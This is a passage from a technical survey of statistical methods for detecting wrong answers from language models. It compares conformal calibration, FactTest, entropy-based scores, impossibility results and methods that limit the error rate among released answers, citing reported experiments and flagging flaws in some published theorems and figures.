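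| Dataset | Llama-2-13B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | 76% (72%) | 72% (70%) | 75% (69%) | 77% (72%) |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 75% (72%) | 76% (74%) | 74% (72%) | 76% (75%) |
| TriviaQA | 86% (85%) | 87% (86%) | 87% (87%) | 90% (89%) |

The gains over the best single score are only 0 to 6 percentage points, but a developer wouldn't know beforehand which score would be best, and a bad choice can do far worse. On TriviaQA with Mistral-7B, lexical similarity caught none of the wrong answers at this false alarm rate, despite an AUROC of 0.86. The combination caught 87%, even though it included that score. Averaged over all the models and datasets, the combination's AUROC was 0.894, compared with 0.875 for the best single score and 0.872 for either a majority vote or a simple average.

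The combination did worse than lexical similarity alone when most of its scores failed. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and two correct solutions to the same problem can look quite different, so disagreement between solutions is weak evidence of a wrong answer. The combined method caught 44% of wrong answers from Llama-3.2-3B and 18% from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while lexical similarity alone caught 64% and 33%. On CoQA with Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model that writes long answers, the combination caught 41% and lexical similarity 58%. Adding a useless score means fewer wrong answers are caught, because it creates extra chances for false alarms and the thresholds have to be stricter.

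In these results, a question counts as right only if at least 18 of the 20 answers (16 on HaluEval, 14 on GSM8K) overlap enough in wording with a reference answer. If a model answers a TriviaQA question correctly 17 times out of 20, the question counts as wrong, and flagging one of those 17 right answers isn't recorded as a false alarm. The limit therefore protects only questions that the model nearly always gets right. The definition also favors scores based on agreement, because 18 answers that resemble the same reference will usually resemble one another.

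Combining the scores takes less than a tenth of a second. Generating the answers and computing the scores took about three days for each test, mostly on a single GPU.

### The Calibrated Entropy Score

A detector needs less compute if it uses only the token probabilities of one answer, without sampling other answers. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase developed such a score in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026). At each step of an answer, they compute the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. They then keep the average and the highest entropy for each answer.

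Calibration pools the entropies of all the tokens in a set of right answers. Let F(x) be the share of those tokens with entropy x or lower. The Calibrated Entropy Score is

$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F(\text{average entropy}) \times F(\text{highest entropy})}$$

Suppose an answer has three tokens with entropies of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5 nats. The average is 0.6 and the highest is 1.5. If 80% of the tokens in right answers have an entropy of 0.6 or lower, and 95% have 1.5 or lower, the score is √(0.80 × 0.95), or about 0.87.

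This score is not a p-value, although it lies between 0 and 1 and is calibrated on right answers. F describes single tokens, but the score uses the highest entropy in a whole answer. The highest entropy among 50 tokens will usually be near the top of the range even if the answer is right, so a threshold of 0.9 doesn't limit false alarms to 10%. To guarantee that limit, a developer would score a separate set of right answers and use those scores to compute conformal p-values, as with any other score.

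The paper does bound the error in F. If L right answers are available and their token entropies are independent draws from one distribution, then

$$P\left(\text{largest error in } F \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-2Lt^2}$$

Being 95% confident that F is off by at most 0.05 everywhere requires 738 right answers. This counts each answer as a single token. If every answer had ten tokens, 74 answers would be enough. But the general bound allows an error of t in F to change the score by up to √(2t), which is 0.32 when t is 0.05. The bound is tighter for answers whose two F values are not close to zero. If both are at least 0.5, the score is off by at most 0.2.

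### A theorem about long answers

Villani and colleagues also prove that the score becomes nearly perfect as answers get longer. The idea is that an average over many tokens settles close to its expected value. If wrong answers have a higher expected entropy than right ones, a threshold between the two will eventually separate them. Let m be the number of tokens, d the size of the vocabulary, and Δ the distance in nats between the threshold and the expected entropy. The chance that the average falls on the wrong side of the threshold is at most

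$$e^{-2m\Delta^2/(\ln d)^2}$$

A similar term limits false alarms, and the bound on missed wrong answers has a second term for the highest entropy.

Answers to factual questions are too short for this to help. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a distance of 1 nat, the term falls to 0.05 only after about 207 tokens. The typical answer in the experiments had between 4 and 15 tokens, and at 10 tokens the term is 0.87, which is almost no limit. A distance of 1 nat is also generous, because the threshold has to be far enough from both expected values. If these are 1 nat apart, a threshold halfway between them is 0.5 nats from each, and the term then takes about 830 tokens to fall to 0.05.

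The observed differences were much smaller than that. Across the experiments, the median difference in average token entropy between right and wrong answers was 0.19 standard deviations. If one standard deviation is 1 nat, the bound requires more than 20,000 tokens. It requires fewer when a provider reveals only the 20 most likely tokens at each position, since the entropy then can't exceed ln 20, and a distance of 1 nat requires about 13 tokens.

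Length alone may not be enough, because the theorem has two strong conditions. Some tokens in wrong answers must have higher entropy than any token in a right answer can have, and the tokens of all right answers must be independent draws from the same distribution. Villani and colleagues found little correlation between neighboring tokens, with a median of 0.06, but this doesn't rule out differences between whole answers. If a model is less certain throughout its right answers on law than throughout those on geography, a longer legal answer will still have a high average entropy.

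A simulation agreed with the theorem, and both error rates fell below 0.1% at 1,000 tokens. But the simulation drew the token entropies in each artificial answer independently, so it assumed the condition most in doubt. Even with independent entropies, the error rates were 30% to 40% at about 10 tokens.

### Results on real questions

Villani and colleagues tested the score on ten models, including four GPT models, and eight sets of questions, with up to 500 answers for each combination of model and question set. The score's median AUROC was 0.653, compared with 0.652 for both the average token entropy and perplexity (a standard measure based only on the probabilities of the tokens the model chose). The new score's AUROC ranged from 0.50 for Llama-2-7B on questions typed into Google to 0.79 for Llama-3-8B on simple arithmetic problems.

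It also did about as well as methods that need ten answers. Its average rank among 17 methods was 6.29, and the best average rank was 6.16. This saves computation, though plain perplexity saves nearly as much. Embedding regression, which uses repeated answers, had the most first places (32 of 80) and a median AUROC of 0.665.

Calibration contributed almost nothing to these results. When Villani and colleagues replaced half of the calibration tokens with tokens from wrong answers, the median AUROC went from 0.6531 to 0.6533. The ranking of answers hardly depends on F, so the score can rank answers without labels, but limiting false alarms still requires answers that someone has marked as right.

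A detector with an AUROC of 0.653 catches few wrong answers if it can flag only a small share of right ones. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, it catches about 23% of wrong answers when it flags 10% of right ones.

### Random flags meet the guarantee too

A detector that flags 10% of answers at random also has a false alarm rate of 10%, and its detection rate is 10% too. If 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 30 wrong answers and 70 right ones. It then releases 900 answers, of which 270 are wrong, so the share of wrong answers is still 30%.

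A score can meet the limit and still catch fewer wrong answers than random flagging would. In the tests on GSM8K, semantic entropy computed from token probabilities caught 0.2% of wrong answers from one model and 0.8% from the other, at the same 10% false alarm rate. The conformal p-values would be just as valid for a score that caught 90%.

A high detection rate doesn't guarantee that the unflagged answers are reliable either. Llama-3.1-8B got about 75% of TriviaQA questions wrong by the strict definition of a right answer. The combined detector flagged 87% of these wrong answers, but 31% of the answers it didn't flag would still have been wrong.

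Magesh and colleagues note that no theory can guarantee a detection rate without some information about the cases to be detected. For a language model, a calibration set of wrong answers can provide that information. A method called FactTest uses such a set to test the opposite null hypothesis, that the answer is wrong.

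## Guaranteeing the share of wrong answers that are caught

To guarantee a detection rate, a developer needs examples of wrong answers. The null hypothesis is now that a new answer is wrong. The detector releases the answer only if its score would be unusually low for a wrong answer, and flags it otherwise.

*FactTest* (Nie, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses this reversed test to limit the miss rate. A 10% limit means catching at least 90% of wrong answers. FactTest calls a missed wrong answer a Type I error. It calibrates the test on wrong answers alone, whereas Li and colleagues use right ones.

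FactTest's score is high when an answer is likely to be right. The steps below reverse its sign so that a higher score means the answer is more likely to be wrong, as with the earlier scores.

### Choosing the threshold

1. Ask the model a set of questions, mark its answers, and keep the n wrong ones.
2. Score these wrong answers and sort them from the lowest score to the highest.
3. Choose a limit α on the miss rate, and the chance δ of breaking that limit that you are willing to accept.
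4. Find the largest number r that satisfies

$$\sum_{j=0}^{r}\binom{n}{j}\,\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{n-j}\;\le\;\delta$$

5. Set the threshold at the (r + 1)th lowest score. Release a new answer if it scores below the threshold, and flag it otherwise.

The threshold therefore lets r of the n wrong calibration answers through. The sum in step 4 is a binomial tail, the chance that an event with probability α happens at most r times in n independent tries.

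Suppose the calibration set has 100 wrong answers, the limit on the miss rate is 10% and δ is 5%. Call a score "very low" if it is in the lowest 10% of scores for all the wrong answers the model would ever give. The miss rate can exceed 10% only if the threshold is above this range. Since the threshold is the (r + 1)th lowest calibration score, that happens only if r or fewer of the 100 wrong answers have very low scores. On average, ten do. The chance that four or fewer do is 2.4%, and the chance that five or fewer do is 5.8%, which exceeds δ. So r is 4, and the threshold is the fifth-lowest score.

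This argument holds for any model and any score, as long as nobody used the calibration answers to build the score. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) presented it in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* for problems like cancer diagnosis, where telling a sick patient that they are healthy is much worse than telling a healthy patient that they are sick. They also tested setting the threshold so that the error rate in the calibration data is just within the limit. The true error rate then exceeded the limit in about half of 1,000 simulated datasets.

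At the very least, the calibration set has to be large enough for r = 0 to work. The sum is then (1 − α)ⁿ, so

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

With δ at 5%, a 10% limit on the miss rate requires at least 29 wrong answers, a 5% limit requires 59, and a 1% limit requires 299. At the 10% limit, a detector with exactly 29 wrong answers releases only answers that score lower than all of them. With fewer, it flags every answer, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the system useless.

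These are counts of wrong answers, and a good model produces few. If it gets 5% of questions wrong, someone has to mark about 580 answers to find 29 wrong ones, and about 2,000 to find 100.

### An average guarantee and a high-probability guarantee

The conformal p-value can also limit the miss rate if one ranks the new answer among the wrong calibration answers, counting from the lowest score. The detector releases the answer if its p-value is at most α. With 100 wrong calibration answers and a 10% limit, this ordinary conformal rule releases the new answer if at most nine of them score as low or lower, whereas FactTest allows at most four.

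As with false alarms, the ordinary rule keeps the miss rate at or below 10% only on average over possible calibration sets. With FactTest's rule, the developer has at least a 95% chance of drawing a calibration set that keeps the miss rate at or below 10%. The table compares the two rules. When the calibration set contains 100 wrong answers, the ordinary rule's miss rate is above 15% for about one set in 18.

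| Wrong answers in the calibration set | Let through by FactTest | Chance that the miss rate exceeds 10% | Let through by the ordinary rule | Chance that the miss rate exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 (flags everything) | 0% | 1 | 39% |
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 2 | 43% |
| 100 | 4 | 2.4% | 9 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 84 | 4.9% | 99 | 48% |

The average guarantee may be enough for a provider that calibrates separately for hundreds of customers and cares about the total number of errors. A hospital with one calibration set has more reason to want FactTest's guarantee, which requires a stricter threshold. With 100 wrong answers in the calibration set, FactTest's average miss rate is 5.0%, half the 10% limit, but the stricter threshold also withholds more right answers. Most of this loss disappears with 1,000 wrong answers, when the average miss rate is 8.5%.

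Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved versions of both guarantees. The average guarantee requires only that the calibration answers and the new answer are exchangeable. The stronger, high-probability guarantee assumes that all of them are independent draws from the same distribution. The binomial formula would count answers to ten rewordings of one question as ten independent answers, even though they may contain little more information than one.

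Vovk also showed that calibrating on a single class gives a guarantee for that class, which is why the wrong answers have to be calibrated separately from the right ones. When Nie and colleagues calibrated a conformal rule on both together, it often rejected every question. When they applied the ordinary rule to wrong answers alone, its results were close to FactTest's, though the released answers were one to two percentage points less accurate. One would expect a small difference when the calibration sets contain thousands of wrong answers.

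### Scores that leave no usable threshold

The guarantee covers every kind of wrong answer, including those that gap estimates miss. If the model repeats the same error every time for just five of 100 wrong calibration answers, those five have a semantic entropy of 0, so the fifth-lowest score is also 0. No new answer can score below 0, so the detector flags every answer.

This could easily happen with current models. When Pawar and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, at least 39% of the questions it answered wrongly on each dataset had a semantic entropy of 0, so with a 10% limit the rule would have flagged every answer.

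Nie and colleagues' simplest score, the entropy of five answers grouped by wording, has a milder version of the problem. Five answers can form only seven combinations of group sizes, so the score has at most seven values, and the detector must treat answers with the same value alike. Raising the limit from 5% to 10% didn't change the accuracy of the released answers in any of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, presumably because releasing the answers with the next score value would have let too many wrong answers through.

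### A theorem about the right answers withheld

A guaranteed detection rate puts no limit on false alarms, so Nie and colleagues prove a second theorem about them. They compare FactTest with the best possible detector, which would know the true chance that each answer is right and release the answer if this chance is above some cut-off τ. No detector with the same limit on its miss rate can release more right answers. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the extra share of right answers that FactTest withholds is at most a constant times

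$$\xi\sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{n}\ln\frac1\delta}\;+\;\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{e_\tau+e}{(1-\tau-e_\tau-e)^2}\cdot G(e_\tau+e)$$

Here p is the share of the model's answers that are right, and ξ depends only on p and τ. The score's error, e, is the largest difference between an answer's true chance of being right and its score, after any rescaling that keeps the answers in the same order. The threshold's error, e_τ, is at least as large as e. G(x) is the share of wrong answers whose true chance is within x of τ.

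The first term comes from the limited size of the calibration set, and it halves when the set has four times as many wrong answers. The second term depends on how well the score approximates the true chance of being right, so more calibration data can't remove it. If the score is poor, FactTest may withhold far more right answers than necessary. The theorem also doesn't limit how many right answers the best detector withholds, which could be many.

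The assumption about the score is very demanding. If a question has exactly one right answer, the true chance of being right is 1 for that answer and 0 for all others. A fact the model knows well and a misconception it always repeats can both have a semantic entropy of 0. Any rescaling gives them the same value, which must be off by at least 0.5 for one of the two. Both e and e_τ are then at least 0.5, so the theorem does not apply, because it requires τ + e_τ + e to be less than 1. On trivia questions, the theorem comes close to assuming that the score already separates right answers from wrong ones.

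### What FactTest withheld in practice

Nie and colleagues tested FactTest on four datasets. ParaRel has questions about single facts, and HotpotQA questions come with the relevant documents. In WiCE and FEVER, the model reads a claim and evidence, then picks one of three verdicts, such as "supported" or "refuted". The table shows the results for OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, with semantic entropy computed from 15 answers and a 5% limit on the miss rate. The last two columns follow from the published accuracies and miss rates.

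| Dataset | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy on released answers | Miss rate | Questions answered | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 37% | 67% | 4.9% | 9% | 83% |
| HotpotQA | 26% | 53% | 3.0% | 5% | 90% |
| WiCE | 65% | 67% | 1.2% | 1% | 99% |
| FEVER | 40% | 84% | 5.0% | 19% | 61% |

The detector caught at least 95% of wrong answers on every dataset, but it also withheld most of the right ones. On HotpotQA, it let through one answer in twenty, and almost half of those were wrong. For ParaRel, Nie and colleagues also report the share of right answers withheld, which was 85%. That share ranged from 85% to 92% across three model sizes and two entropy scores.

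The paper highlights accuracy gains of more than 40 percentage points on WiCE and FEVER. Its table shows a gain of that size on FEVER, based on well over a thousand released answers. The WiCE results are much weaker evidence. For OpenLLaMA-7B, accuracy rose from 73% to 90%, but the published rates imply that the detector released only ten of 958 answers, nine of them right. Ten answers picked at random would include at least nine right ones about 20% of the time.

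On FEVER with LLaMA-7B, the detector caught 95% of the wrong answers, which met its target, but it also withheld about 96% of the right ones. The released answers were therefore less accurate than the model's answers as a whole, 33% compared with 36%. Flagging 95% of answers at random would have caught the same share of wrong answers on average and withheld slightly fewer right ones.

The measured miss rate exceeded 5% in 10 of 78 tests, and the highest was 6.9%. Most of these cases could be due to chance. The 6.9% came from WiCE, where the detector missed 18 of about 259 wrong answers and the 5% limit allows about 13. But in one FEVER test the detector missed 6.0% of about 6,400 wrong answers, which is hard to explain by chance. The calibration questions there may not have fully resembled the test questions, and FactTest has a separate correction for such differences.

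With a better score, the method released more accurate answers and withheld fewer right ones. Nie and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's hidden states and token probabilities and used its output as the score on ParaRel. At the same 5% limit, 85% to 90% of released answers were right, compared with 65% to 80% for the entropy scores. They report that this version withheld only 35% to 44% of right answers, which is inconsistent with the accuracies and miss rates they give for the classifier. Those imply about 60%, which is still far less than the entropy scores withheld.

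A looser limit also lets the system answer many more questions. In another test on ParaRel, the researchers first trained OpenLLaMA-3B on half of the training questions, which raised its accuracy to 62%, and calibrated the system on the other half. With a 5% limit, the system answered 17% of questions, and 94% of those answers were right. With a 15% limit, it answered 46% of questions, and 90% of those answers were right. By the same arithmetic as before, the share of right answers withheld fell from about 74% to 33%.

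For commercial models that hide their token probabilities, another model can compute the score. Nie and colleagues used OpenLLaMA-7B to compute scores for questions that GPT-4o answered. With a 10% limit, accuracy on ParaRel rose from 66% to 83% and FactTest missed 8% of the wrong answers, but it withheld about 80% of the right ones. The researchers also ran SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether repeated answers contradict one another, with a fixed threshold, and it missed 83% of the wrong answers. But SelfCheckGPT released about 92% of GPT-4o's answers and FactTest about 16%, so their accuracies on released answers (70% and 83%) don't show which is the better detector.

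### Whether a detector can learn from true statements alone

FactTest requires errors that have been marked as errors, and these are harder to collect than true statements, which fill textbooks and encyclopedias. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that, in an idealized setting and for most collections of possible truths, a detector cannot learn to recognize false statements from true ones alone, however many it is given.

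The setting adapts a problem that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967, in which a learner sees sentences of an unknown language and must identify the language. Here, a "language" is the set of all statements that are true in some possible world. The detector has a list of candidate worlds that doesn't identify the real one. An adversary picks the real world and reveals its true statements one at a time, in any order, as long as each appears eventually. The detector can also check whether the model can produce a given statement and whether that statement is true in a given candidate world. After each new statement, it guesses whether the model ever produces anything false. It succeeds if all its guesses are right from some point on, even if it can never confirm that it has reached that point.

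A simple case shows why this can fail. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) uses examples built from the set of all integers and the sets that leave out one integer. Suppose every possible statement has a number and the model can produce all of them. In one candidate world every statement is true, so the model never errs, and in each of the others exactly one statement is false.

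The adversary reveals the statements in order but holds back statement 1. If statement 1 is false, the detector must eventually say that the model errs. Each time it says so, the adversary reveals the statement it was holding back and holds back the lowest-numbered unrevealed statement instead. If the detector ever stops saying that the model errs, the statement held back at that point is false, and the detector is wrong from then on. If it never stops, every statement eventually appears, so the model never errs and the detector has been wrong infinitely often. The detector fails because it can't distinguish a false statement from a true one that hasn't appeared yet.

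Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for exactly those collections of worlds in which a learner can identify the real one. Dana Angluin described these collections in 1980. Each world must have a finite set of true statements, and any candidate world that is only part of that world must leave out at least one of them. The integers have no such set, because for any finite set of integers, some candidate world contains them all but leaves out another integer. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) points out that even the collection of regular languages, which are among the simplest in computer science, fails this condition.

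The proof has two directions. If a learner can identify the real world, a detector can use it and then check each of the model's statements against that world. Conversely, if a working detector exists, a learner can treat each candidate world as if it were a model and use the detector to test whether it "hallucinates". The detector eventually flags any candidate that contains false statements, and the learner rules out any candidate that lacks a true statement when that statement appears. Eventually, the first remaining candidate is the real world.

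Some collections do meet Angluin's condition. Suppose that in each world the true statements are the multiples of some number. The greatest common divisor of the numbers revealed so far will eventually equal that number, which identifies the world, so the number itself serves as the fingerprint. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly give this collection as an impossible case, but the mistake doesn't affect their theorem.

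Detection becomes possible for any countable collection of worlds if the adversary has to list all statements, true and false, and label each one. Whenever a statement labelled "false" appears, the detector checks whether the model can produce it. If the model can produce any false statement, that statement will eventually appear in the list and the detector will catch it. The detector doesn't use the statements labelled "true".

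### How the theorem relates to calibration

Karbasi and colleagues argue that real detection should be even harder than in their setting, because they allow the detector unlimited time and computing power, assume that its training data contains no mistakes, and treat every statement as clearly true or false. These simplifications strengthen the impossibility result, but others make it less useful as a guide to practice. Their detector must judge the whole model, so a model with one false statement in a billion counts as hallucinating, and it must succeed even for the worst-case choice of world. A practical detector judges one answer at a time and may make some mistakes. It can also use the model's confidence or hidden states, while the detector in the theorem learns only which statements the model can produce. The setting also contains only statements, not questions.

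Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying an easier task, in which the detector only has to decide whether the density of false statements is above some level. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, have since studied error rates in a related problem, where an algorithm has to produce new true statements instead of detecting false ones. They prove that the algorithm can succeed on some collections only if it may keep making errors forever, even if the share of errors shrinks to zero. For any higher error rate, some collections require at least that rate. Tolerating errors can therefore change what is possible in such settings, but these results don't settle whether it does so for detection.

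Calibration on right answers alone is compatible with the theorem because it guarantees only a false alarm rate, not the share of wrong answers caught. FactTest requires wrong answers because right answers contain no information about how wrong ones score, which is clear even without the theorem.

The theorem and FactTest also use labelled errors differently. In the theorem, the labels eventually cover every false statement, and the detector looks them up. FactTest uses a small random sample of the model's own errors to learn how such errors usually score, and its guarantee allows for some missed errors. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors reliable detection would need in their setting. For FactTest's weaker guarantee, with a 10% limit on missed errors and 95% confidence, 29 labelled errors are enough to set a threshold, but not enough to make it useful.

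## Limiting the error rate among released answers

People who use a question-answering system see only the answers it releases, so they may care more about what share of those answers are wrong than about how many errors the detector caught. A detector can catch most errors and still release a high proportion of wrong answers. FactTest caught 97% of OpenLLaMA-3B's wrong answers on HotpotQA, but almost half of the few answers it released were wrong.

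The released-answer error rate depends on the detection rate d, the false alarm rate f and the model's original error rate μ:

$$\text{released-answer error rate} = \frac{\mu(1-d)}{\mu(1-d)+(1-\mu)(1-f)}$$

Because the released-answer error rate depends on μ, it can vary widely for the same detector, as with the 5.1% and 0.65% in the earlier example of 1,000 answers. A limit on this rate also doesn't determine the detection rate. With a 5% limit, if the model gets 4% of questions wrong, the system can release everything and catch no errors. If the model gets 30% wrong, the detector must catch at least 88% of the wrong answers, or at least 94% if it also flags half of the right ones.

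The calibration set therefore has to contain right and wrong answers in the proportions expected in use. A set of only right answers, as in Li and colleagues' method, or only wrong ones, as in FactTest, isn't enough.

### Wrong answers as a share of all questions

Some methods limit a different quantity that sounds almost the same. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, study systems that turn questions into database queries. They describe the promise of conformal abstention, which is that the probability of releasing a wrong answer to a new question is at most α. A withheld answer counts as no error, and the denominator includes every question:

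$$\text{share of all questions} = \text{share released} \times \text{released-answer error rate}$$

Suppose a system releases 200 of 1,000 answers, and 100 of those are wrong. Only 10% of questions end in a released wrong answer, so the system meets a 10% limit on that share, yet half of the answers its users read are wrong. That share is a reasonable measure for an organization that counts the total harm from errors, but it doesn't much help a reader decide whether to trust a particular answer.

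This quantity is easier to control because loosening the threshold can only add released wrong answers. With n calibration questions, the standard method, conformal risk control, picks the loosest threshold at which

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers released}+1}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

With 199 questions and a 10% limit, up to 19 released answers can be wrong. As with a conformal p-value, the guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, and it depends on someone marking the answers correctly.

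The error rate among released answers is hard to control mainly because it can rise or fall as the threshold loosens. If one of the ten lowest-scoring answers is wrong, releasing those ten gives an error rate of 10%. If the next ten are all right, releasing them too lowers the rate to 5%.

### The least that a system must withhold

If a model's original error rate is above the target, no detector can meet the target without withholding some answers. Let p be the share of answers released. At most αp of all answers can be both released and wrong. The withheld answers make up 1 − p of the total, and at most all of them are wrong. So

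$$\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad 1-p \ge \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

If 30% of a system's answers are wrong and the target is an error rate of at most 5% among released answers, the system must withhold at least 26% of its answers (0.25/0.95). A perfect detector could achieve this minimum. Out of 1,000 answers, it would withhold 263 wrong ones and release the 700 right ones and the remaining 37 wrong ones, which are about 5% of the 737 released.

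Liu and colleagues credit the formula to Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* Kotte says the algebra is elementary and this version of the bound is standard, and traces the theory of when to withhold a prediction to Chow's 1970 work. Kotte's own refinement is for tasks graded with partial credit, and makes no difference when every answer is either right or wrong.

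The minimum share of answers a model must withhold can be large. Kotte tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, whose average error rates were 33% on humanities questions, 44% on TriviaQA and 80% on an open version of Natural Questions. To meet a 10% error target, they would have to withhold at least 26%, 38% and 78% of their answers, respectively. The best current models have much lower minimums. Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 13% of the AA-Omniscience questions it attempts wrong, so it would have to withhold at least 8% of its answers to meet a 5% target.

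Real detectors withhold more answers than the minimum because they rank some right answers as riskier than some wrong ones. The detector in the 1,000-answer example withheld 41% of answers to reach an error rate of about 5%, while a perfect detector would have withheld 26%. A score that ranks answers more accurately can close that gap, but better calibration can't.

### An upper bound on the error rate

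Choosing the loosest threshold at which the calibration answers meet the target leaves no margin for chance variation in the calibration sample. When Tong and colleagues tried the same approach with a different error rate, the true rate exceeded the limit about half the time.

Wang, Duan and colleagues, in *COIN*, instead calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be. For each threshold, they count the m calibration answers it would release and the w of those that are wrong. They then find the highest error rate R at which so few errors would still have at least a chance δ of occurring:

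$$P\bigl(\text{Binomial}(m,R)\le w\bigr)\ge\delta$$

This R is known as the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. COIN picks the loosest threshold at which it is no higher than the target.

Suppose a threshold releases 100 calibration answers, five of them wrong, and δ is 5%. The upper bound on the error rate is then 10.2%, so the threshold fails a 10% target. With four wrong answers, the bound is 8.9% and the threshold passes. FactTest applies the same binomial calculation to the share of wrong answers that are released, whereas COIN applies it to the share of released answers that are wrong. The minimum sample size is therefore the same. For a 10% target, COIN needs a threshold that releases at least 29 calibration answers, even if all of them are right.

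COIN guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the threshold it selects keeps the true error rate among released answers within the target. This requires a calibration set of independent questions from the same source as the new ones, with every answer marked right or wrong. A smaller set makes the threshold more conservative. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-14B and a 15% target, the average error rate among released answers was 12.6% when half the data was used for calibration and 10.2% when a tenth was.

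COIN's published formula requires the bound to meet the target at every stricter threshold too. Taken literally, this would release no answers, because a threshold that releases a single right calibration answer has a bound of 95%. A working version therefore has to skip the strictest thresholds. Wang and colleagues justify choosing the loosest passing threshold on the grounds that error rates typically rise as thresholds loosen. This is a weak point in the proof, because if error rates don't rise this way, several unsafe thresholds may each have a chance of passing by luck, and the total chance of choosing one can exceed 5%.

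Kotte avoids this assumption by fixing a list of thresholds in advance. The procedure starts with the strictest threshold that releases at least 20 calibration answers, tests progressively looser ones, and stops at the first failure. It can accept an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes its test by chance, which happens with probability at most δ.

Stopping early can miss usable thresholds. With a 10% target and Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler and looser bound, Kotte's test fails any threshold that releases fewer than 150 calibration answers, even if all of them are right. This may partly explain why the procedure rarely found a usable threshold. Across 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target (5% to 20%), it found one in 51, 72 or 80, depending on which of three bounds Kotte used. High original error rates explain many of the other failures.

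### A limit on the average

An upper bound withholds extra answers to guard against an unlucky calibration set. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, try to avoid that cost by controlling only the average. Let S be 1 if the system releases an answer and 0 otherwise, and let Z be 1 if it releases a wrong one. Then

$$\frac{E[Z]}{E[S]}\le\alpha \quad\text{exactly when}\quad E[Z-\alpha S]\le 0$$

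as long as the system releases something. In effect, each released wrong answer scores 1 − α points, each released right answer scores −α, and withheld answers score nothing. LEC picks the loosest threshold at which the calibration answers total −1 or less. The extra point is meant to allow for the new answer. With a 10% target and 100 released answers, nine can be wrong, because 9 × 0.9 − 91 × 0.1 = −1.

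The table compares the rules for a 10% target, with 95% confidence for the two bounds.

| Rule | Wrong answers allowed among 100 released | Wrong answers allowed among 1,000 released |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 10 | 100 |
| LEC | 9 | 99 |
| COIN with the Clopper–Pearson bound | 4 | 84 |
| COIN with Hoeffding's bound | Fails even with none | 61 |

LEC's average error rate pools the answers that would be released across all possible calibration sets. A calibration set that leads to a high error rate therefore barely affects the average if its threshold releases few answers. Users of a system calibrated on that set would still face that high rate.

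Wang and colleagues tested LEC on TriviaQA with a 5% target error rate. With Qwen2.5-14B, LEC released 72% of the model's right answers, the Clopper–Pearson bound released 62%, and Hoeffding's bound gave no usable threshold. With Llama-3.1-70B, all three released at least 95%. No method gave a usable threshold for Vicuna-7B. Compared with LEC, requiring 95% confidence through the Clopper–Pearson bound usually lowered the share of right answers released by no more than ten percentage points.

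LEC can also calibrate a system that passes difficult questions to a second model. With a target error rate of 5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-3B alone released 20.3% of its answers. Adding Llama-3.1-8B as a backup raised this to 33.9%, but Llama alone released about 33.4%, so most of the gain came from having a better model. The two models' thresholds had to be chosen together. When they were set separately for the same target, the combined error rate exceeded the target, probably because the backup received only the difficult questions.

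### A counterexample and two repairs

LEC's central theorem, that the average error rate is at most α for any exchangeable data, is false. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the LEC paper, constructs an artificial distribution in which LEC has an average error rate of 20.8% with 25 calibration answers and a 20% target.

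Proofs of this kind compare the threshold chosen from the calibration answers with the one that would be chosen if the new answer were included. When loosening a threshold can only add errors, leaving out one answer has a predictable effect on the threshold. But LEC's running total falls with each right answer and rises with each wrong one, so leaving out one answer can move the loosest acceptable threshold a long way in either direction.

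The problem seems to have little effect in practice. In the same paper's tests of four Qwen models on three question sets, LEC's error rate never exceeded 20.23% with a 20% target. LEC roughly meets its target on average, but no proof guarantees that it will.

*Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee. It requires LEC's condition to hold at every stricter threshold as well, with a small correction that vanishes as the calibration set grows. Lin and Dong prove that, as the calibration set grows, the average error rate eventually falls below the target or comes arbitrarily close to it, provided the system keeps releasing some share of its answers. The theorem doesn't bound the error rate for a calibration set of a given size, such as 500 or 1,000 answers.

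They report that, with a target error rate of 15%, their method released 46% of answers on CoQA and 59% on a set of medical questions. When the number of calibration answers for CoQA increased from 100 to 1,500, the share of answers released rose from 31% to 48%, and the share of trials that exceeded the target error rate fell from 26% to 12%.

These figures are hard to trust. The published rule would release nothing at a 15% target unless several answers tied for the lowest score, because the strictest threshold otherwise releases one calibration answer, which contributes at best −0.15 points, and the rule requires a total of about −0.85. The results also conflict. For Llama-3.1-8B on the medical questions, a threshold that releases half the answers releases 9.6 wrong ones per 100 questions, but the new method reportedly releases 55% of answers and only 7.7 wrong ones per 100 questions.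 Both use the same scores, so releasing more answers should not reduce the number of wrong ones.

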